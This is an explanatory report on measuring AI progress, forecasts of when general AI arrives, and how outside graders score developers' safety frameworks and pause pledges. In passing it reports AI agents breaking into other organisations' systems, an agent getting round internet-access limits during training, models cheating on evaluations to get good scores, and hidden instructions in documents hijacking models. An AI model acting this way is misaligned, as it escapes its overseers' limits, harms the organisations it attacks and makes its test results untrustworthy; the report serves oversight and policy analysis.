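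### Can software stand for dangerous work?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines how far the time-horizon trend extends beyond software, to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The horizon for software therefore cannot be used as the horizon for a dangerous activity in another field, even if both are growing.

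Cyberattacks are the closest match, since METR's set includes cybersecurity tasks and the UK institute's separate cyber tests also show rapid growth. METR's use of people new to a project also fits, because an intruder doesn't know the victim's network either. But METR's tasks don't penalize mistakes, and in a real attack a clumsy step can alert the defenders.

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, people might lose control of them. Much of that work is software, but it also includes choosing what to try, and models were weak at this in METR's November tests.

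For biological weapons, the link between a model's time horizon and the risk it poses is much looser. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used o3 and Claude Opus 4, which had horizons of 121 and 101 minutes, roughly 30 times GPT-4's. Yet the trial found no clear benefit on its core tasks, a result nobody could have predicted from the models' horizons on software tasks. There is no obvious way to measure manipulation by task length, because a message that changes somebody's mind may take five minutes to write.

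The success rate that matters also depends on the danger. If failure has no consequences and success is easy to recognise, a criminal can simply run the agent again. Three independent attempts at 50% would succeed at least once 88% of the time. But repeated attempts help less if the agent always fails at some tasks. With a pattern like GPT-5's, in which the agent always succeeds at a third of tasks, never succeeds at another third and succeeds half the time at the rest, three attempts raise the success rate from 50% to only 63%. For an attacker who gets one chance before the victim reacts, the horizon at 80% success or higher is more relevant.

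Even an accurate extrapolation predicts only when AI will gain a capability, not whether or when that capability will cause harm. If a model reaches a 167-hour horizon in February 2027, it could complete about half of a set of well-specified software tasks that each take a person a month of work, but the later steps in a pathway to harm might take years or never happen.

The capability could also arrive before it appears on METR's chart, because METR plots models by release date and does not test every release, and developers use new models internally before releasing them.

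## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks that AI can do, but governments also want to know when AI could take over most human work. Nobody can measure that date in advance, so researchers ask people to forecast it. The forecasts range from 2027 to 2098. Forecasters disagree about AI, but much of the range comes from differences in the questions they answered.

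### Four forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading outlets in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to reach a time horizon of about an hour.

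Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time.

The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then surge. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For AGI, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an earlier median date of around 2031 from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

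| Source | Date of answers | Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | AI experts on its panel | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
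| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 volunteers | One system can pass four specific tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | 26 October 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | One system can pass a harder set of tests, including a robotic one | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | The group itself, using a mathematical model | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in its previous forecast |

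Surveys differ in their respondents as well as their questions. The AI Impacts survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

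### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts' survey has the clearest example of inconsistent forecasts. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and phrasing probably contribute.

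That gap is almost three times as large as the change in the forecast over eight years. The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that researchers expect full automation within 20 years or that they don't expect it for more than 70.

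On Metaculus, the date depends on a checklist. An early version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it;
- score at least 90% on sentences that require common sense to interpret;
- score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
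- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

In October 2026, the community gave a 25% chance that such a system had appeared by 23 September, more than a month earlier. AI companies have little reason to keep SAT papers out of their training data or teach their best models an old game, so this is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run the tests.

The harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. It also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. These requirements make the median date about three years later. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces this question for another forecasting site.

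The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter again. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. One difficult occupation could delay AGI for years under this definition. Most of the panel must then agree that the system qualifies, which may add further delay.

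A looser definition of AGI can produce much earlier forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small. The result is compatible with the institute's median of 2050, because a system could meet this definition long before it outperformed top professionals in every office job.

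Wording can also change what a percentage means. In another question, the institute asked what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. They expect 90% of panelists to say it happened if it does, and 5% to say so if it doesn't. Their median estimate of the share of panelists who will say it happened is therefore 5%, although they think the probability of rapid progress is 20%. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. It asks for a probability in its AGI question, which avoids this problem.

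### Why "2050" means about 40%

It is easy to read the institute's result as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the overall chance of AGI by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts gave conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, so the same calculation gives overall chances of about 20% and 60% by those years. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

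These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The following table shows two invented panels of three experts, both with medians of 80% and 50% on the two questions.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | Panel 1: by 2050 if before 2100 | Panel 1: by 2050 overall | Panel 2: by 2050 if before 2100 | Panel 2: by 2050 overall |
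|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the true median is 45% for one and 25% for the other. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

A median also gives little information about how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of about 81% or higher of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it about 30% or lower.

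### Forecasts that moved in opposite directions

On 31 August 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. By late July 2026, it had moved to August 2028. The expected arrival was then about 25 months away, compared with about 20 months almost a year earlier. In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for an automated coder earlier.

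The Metaculus trend then reversed. By 26 October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, ten months away. The date for the harder question also moved earlier, from October 2032 in July to November 2030 in October. Someone who looked only in July could have concluded that forecasters were becoming more sceptical, which was no longer true by October.

The two sources' dates could move in opposite directions without contradicting each other. The AI Futures Project originally based its model on METR's measurements of coding ability, which were rising quickly. The Metaculus question also depends on a video game and on what was in the training data, so better coding may not bring its date closer. A forecast can also move because its method changed. In August the AI Futures Project added evidence about how much AI speeds up work and about companies' revenue, and its dates became slightly earlier again.

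The institute's panel allows a cleaner comparison because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change was modest, with about three-quarters of participants moving by no more than one point, and the question was more about AI's effects than its arrival date.

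### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some shorter-range forecasts can now be compared with what happened. The first two rows below come from the institute's panel, the third from its 2022 tournament, and the rest from Epoch AI's analysis of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The gaps between the last two columns matter more here than the benchmark names.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
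| Best score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% chance from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | It did |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
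| Cybench (security exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for the programming test was off by about three problems, though the miss looks serious as a percentage. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 level soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would mean solving about two.

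The experts also forecast task lengths. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 196 days, the slowest of METR's January estimates, it would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of the year, close to the experts' forecast of 3.4. The same trend would reach eight hours in August 2027, but the median expert did not expect that until 2030. Together, the experts' two forecasts imply that the doubling time will lengthen to more than two years. That may happen, but there is no sign of it in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

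Experts also underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on four measures, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. But both groups overestimated progress in another technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

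The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. When it graded *AI 2027* against events, it found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 or 32 months. This was not a large error for a scenario that many people considered extreme.

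The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis came mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted benchmark results fairly well, but their forecast of revenue growth was off by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar weapons risks from medium to high, which it did. OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, so the change is weaker evidence of danger than the benchmark results are of ability.

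### Does a good record on short questions help with long ones?

So far, there is little evidence that the people who forecast 2025 best can also predict when AGI will arrive. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and participants' accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected very capable AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

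Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores can't settle disagreements about when AGI will arrive, because people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every score correctly and still expect a long wait, because tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

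In the tournament, individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. This is a good reason to start a one-year forecast from the trend. It is less useful for forecasting AGI, because no existing trend line has a known point at which AI becomes better than people at every job.

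The record should still affect how people read the surveys. Experts who gave a late date for AGI because they expected slow benchmark progress have a reason to move that date earlier if benchmarks have improved faster than they expected. Experts who always thought benchmarks were a poor guide have much less reason to change their dates.

### Scenarios instead of a date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents scenarios from the OECD rather than a single date. In these scenarios, AI progress has stalled, slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated by 2030. If progress accelerates, AI could match or exceed people at most mental work.

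Scenarios are useful for decisions that have to work in more than one future. A government could ask whether a proposed rule would be worthwhile if AI progress stalled and still adequate if it accelerated. A median date alone doesn't show how widely forecasts vary. For Metaculus's harder question, the median is November 2030, but the middle half of the forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

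A list of plausible scenarios doesn't show how much money to spend preparing for each one. A government with a limited budget needs at least rough probabilities, and without them nobody can later score the scenarios for accuracy.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

The accelerated scenario depends largely on whether AI can do AI research. If each new model helps developers build the next one even sooner, progress could keep speeding up.

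For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which may make them better informed, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

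METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%, according to Bengio and colleagues. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

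People who expect a large acceleration can now cite more direct evidence, such as the speed-up that METR's researchers found at Anthropic and the gains OpenAI's agents have made on long research tasks. Sceptics can point to METR's doubts about how much of that speed-up came from AI, and to the models' weakness at research that requires judgement.

The two sides disagree mainly about bottlenecks. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers work towards ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change improved a model. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster but leaves the other 20%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. A 100-day project would then take 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would take 20 days.

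To fit six years of progress into two, research has to go three times as fast. If AI makes the parts it can help with ten times faster, those parts would have to make up about 74% of the work. Evidence that AI writes most of a company's code would not establish this, because writing code may take up a much smaller share of the time. But researchers can adapt by choosing experiments that need less waiting, so the share of work that AI can't speed up isn't fixed.

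Whether an acceleration continues depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first of ten equal improvements takes 12 months. If better AI makes each one take 20% less time than the one before, all ten take about four and a half years. If each takes 10% longer because the easy ideas have gone, they take about 16 years. Nobody has enough data to tell which pattern is closer to the truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast, because progress could stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

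Metaculus forecasters are similarly unsure. They expect about 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, but the middle half of their forecasts runs from eight months to almost ten years.

### Arrival dates and harm

None of these forecasts predicts when AI will do serious damage. Some harms would come later than AGI, because organisations need time to adopt a technology. Astral Codex Ten puts the median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge work at 2034, and gives a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of that work within ten years of that AI's arrival. Mass unemployment could therefore come long after AI is able to do most knowledge work.

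Other harms can occur before AGI. A criminal can use a model that is good at cyberattacks even if it can't do an accountant's job or assemble a model car. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although they met neither the institute's definition of AGI nor AI Impacts' definition of machines that can do every task. A government that waited for either milestone before acting would have acted only after the first damage had occurred.

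Harm is a separate question in the surveys. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. The question had no deadline, so combining the 10% with the year 2042 does not give a forecast of disaster by 2042.

Metaculus does connect the two by asking whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The 168 people who forecast on the question gave this a 1% chance. But nobody would be alive to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction, so the usual incentive to be accurate is missing. The question also leaves out disasters that humanity would survive, including most of those that would count as catastrophic on the scale Saeri and colleagues used.

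## Grading developers' safety policies

Since forecasters can't say when a dangerous capability will arrive, a lot depends on developers' frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers each promised governments that it would publish one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

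A few more companies joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve published frameworks and names six companies that had promised one but not published it, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published anything.

### What the frameworks contain

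Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, which also produced the cyber risk models, think a company's safety framework should have four parts. It should explain how the company looks for risks; state how much risk the company will accept and which test results would show that a model is near that limit; list the safeguards the company will then apply; and name the people who decide and the people who check them.

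The real policies differ greatly, as these five examples show. The examples come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, several of which have since changed.

| Company | Risks covered | Example of a threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI improving itself | One generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Halt further development" at the Critical level |
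| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Uplift in reference scenarios" for weapons | A list of safeguards that it "may include" |
| Meta | Weapons and cyberattacks | The model "would uniquely enable" a listed scenario | Stop development if safeguards fail |
| Amazon | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | "Material uplift" to an attacker | Hold back deployment |
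| xAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", a Meta model can't cross it if a competitor's model already makes the attack possible. Anthropic's policy had a related clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. Each company can defend such a clause by arguing that its own restraint would achieve little, but if they all base their standards on one another's, they can all end up lowering them.

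Most companies also leave out some risks without giving a reason. Cohere, however, says it leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because research on their likelihood is too immature.

### From a sentence to a score

The SaferAI team graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each criterion gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, depending on how fully the text addresses it. A company that writes "we may" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores. The team published its reasons for the scores, with supporting quotations from the policies.

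Take Amazon's policy on pausing. If a model has a dangerous capability that existing safeguards can't contain, Amazon writes, "we will not deploy the model until" it has added better ones. For full marks, the company would have to promise to stop development or deployment, explain how it would do so before the risk became unacceptable, and explain how it would withdraw a model already in use. Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. Some passages mention only public deployment, so its own staff might still be able to use the model. The graders gave this policy 25%, which then feeds into the overall score as follows:

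| Level | Calculation | Amazon's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pause policy | Graders' judgement | 25% |
| Putting the risk limit into practice | Pause policy counts for 20%, three other groups of criteria for 80% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The row above counts for 65%, how well the company defines its risk limit (7%) for 35% | 16% |
| Overall | Average of the four parts: 11%, 16%, 23% and 21% | 18% |

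The pause policy therefore makes up 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%, of the overall score. Amazon earned about 0.8 of a percentage point from it, and a perfect policy would have added 2.4 more. This weight is arguably too low, because the thresholds would have much less force without a promise to pause.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by using what other companies have already written.

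Companies could improve most in governance, where the median score was 20% and copying the best existing text would score 75%. They can appoint risk officers and audit committees, as banks do. In risk analysis, copying the best text would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do it well. None of the twelve policies states the probability at which a given amount of harm becomes unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability.

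### Seven graders and nine companies

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These range from testing and whistleblower protection to how well models do on public safety benchmarks. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

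Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about. They decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. A score of 2.0 is a C, and 2.3 is a C+. The last column shows SaferAI's scores for comparison.

| Company | Index: overall | Index: safety frameworks only | SaferAI |
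|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No framework |

Some letter grades depended on very small differences in score. OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, missed a C+ this time by 0.02, while Google DeepMind cleared the threshold for a C by 0.01. Every company had its worst or joint-worst result in existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category, a D+.

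### Why the rankings differ

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence SaferAI had gathered to grade frameworks, but the institute's own experts assigned the grades.

The largest disagreements are over Meta and xAI. SaferAI puts Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta describes specific attack scenarios, makes firmer promises about monitoring its models after release, and uses fewer phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's experts put Google DeepMind clearly ahead overall, partly because they also grade safety research and openness. They also preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's. Both companies had updated their frameworks by the time the experts graded them, so the difference from SaferAI's ranking could be due to either the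 new texts or the experts' judgement.

xAI scores 16% from SaferAI, close to the median, but gets an F from the institute. The most striking gap is on safety culture, where SaferAI gives xAI 58%, second only to Anthropic, for promises such as protecting whistleblowers and possibly surveying its staff. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both findings can be correct, because one is about what xAI wrote and the other is about what an outsider could find at the company.

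Culture is hard to grade from outside, and the institute admits that its method may undervalue it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in late 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports his argument that people needed to look beyond specific rules and laws and talk about culture. Neither OpenAI's 33% from SaferAI nor its C from the institute would have shown a reader that the person writing its safety reports thought the company was far too careless.

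The scales also differ. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which would be a failing mark in most schools, while the institute's experts gave the company's framework a B-. The two scales aren't interchangeable because SaferAI compares companies with an ideal based on industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades.

### Evidence that a promise is kept

SaferAI grades only what companies promise. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The *AI Safety Index* also looks at tests that companies have run, and its benchmark results give some evidence of whether safeguards work. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

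For three common promises, the missing evidence might look like this:

| Promise | Evidence that the company carried it out | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Block help with biological weapons | An auditor confirms that the filters cover every product and customer | Skilled outsiders try to get past them for a set number of hours and report how often they succeed |
| Protect the model's weights | An auditor inspects who can copy them | An authorised team tries to steal them and fails |
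| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Training records show which runs stopped, and when | Testers repeat the attack or failure that caused the pause, and the new safeguards stop it |

Few companies have promised to let anyone collect such evidence. G42 commits to annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic committed to roughly annual reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

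Outsiders can test safeguards in public products without permission, and two organisations began publishing such results in December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One part of the index measures whether models still refuse when testers use common tricks to get round their safeguards.

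The other is a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that hidden instructions in a document or web page hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating to get a good score, 0.8%, while Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. One company can therefore rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on another, partly because it sells several models, and a single grade for Google would hide this difference.

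Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the company developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia. The tests also can't assess the security of model weights or the models that companies use only internally, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

### What the grades missed in 2026

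In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever competitors did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, including an argument by Holden Karnofsky, the advocate of if-then commitments, who now works at the company. Stelling and colleagues contrast this explanation with the conduct of xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without giving clear reasons.

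The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The loss of Anthropic's pledge would barely change the company's score under SaferAI's method. SaferAI had graded the old pause policy at 50%. If that grade fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would drop by 1.6 percentage points, enough to put it just behind OpenAI. A reader who looked only at the total could easily miss the most discussed change in the document.

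A reader who did notice it might have concluded that Anthropic would not pause, but six months later both Anthropic and OpenAI did, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which covered training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes that decision to an agent getting round limits on its internet access during a training run.

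The documents therefore gave too pessimistic a picture of whether these companies would ever stop. The scores were also too reassuring for anyone who read them as a ranking of who would have the fewest accidents, since the two highest-scoring companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were the ones whose agents had caused the breaches. This doesn't show that low scorers are safer, because Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable agents, and they looked for breaches and disclosed what they found.

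A company's policy can also look better than its conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report. A draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds.

The 2026 pauses don't show that written pledges are unnecessary. The companies paused after an accident, on terms they chose themselves, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. The old pledge was meant to make Anthropic stop before any damage occurred, even if a competitor kept going and overtook it. We can't tell from a short pause after an embarrassing breach whether either company would do that.

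Even a pledge that remains in force can be hard to check. In the version of its framework that SaferAI graded, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical, with its full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The company may well have had adequate safeguards, but under the framework its own leadership decides whether they are adequate, so an outsider with only the document can't tell whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

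### Do companies respond to grades?

Graders hope to change policies mainly through reputation. A company with a poor grade may find it harder to recruit researchers who care about safety, or to persuade regulators to trust it. Investors can use the grades to judge how exposed a company is to an accident, and businesses that build products on a model can see what liabilities they might take on. Grades also show which commitments competitors have already made, so a company can hardly call those commitments impractical. Gray Swan's Kolter hopes for a "race to the top".

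There are some signs of engagement. In the previous edition, five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Overall grades have also risen since the first edition, when Anthropic received a C, Meta an F, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum account reproduced in an early 2025 forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. All four companies had higher grades by July 2026.

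It's hard to credit grading for this. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, and these laws probably had more influence than the grades. The indicators and the graders also changed between editions. Four of the most closely watched companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them, and xAI, whose grade fell, stopped answering the survey. If reputation has an effect, it is probably strongest where a change is easy, such as filling in a questionnaire or describing an existing process in more detail. A promise to stop training could cause a company to lose its position in the market, and a slightly better grade is a small reward for taking that risk.

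### Developers' objections

Companies or their industry body have raised some objections to outside grading, and the graders anticipate others. One is that a company may be more careful in private than its documents suggest, for example because its lawyers fear that detailed promises will be used against it. Stelling and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that a framework is meant to let outsiders hold a company responsible, so exposure to liability is part of its purpose. That is a good answer if the score measures accountability, but it does not make a low score evidence of careless work.

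Karnofsky objects that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a model crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Stelling and colleagues agree that flexibility may be right for a document that helps a company learn. They ask companies to publish a record of each change and the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell learning from backsliding. The record would help outsiders judge revisions made openly, like Anthropic's, but it wouldn't stop staff from interpreting test results generously.

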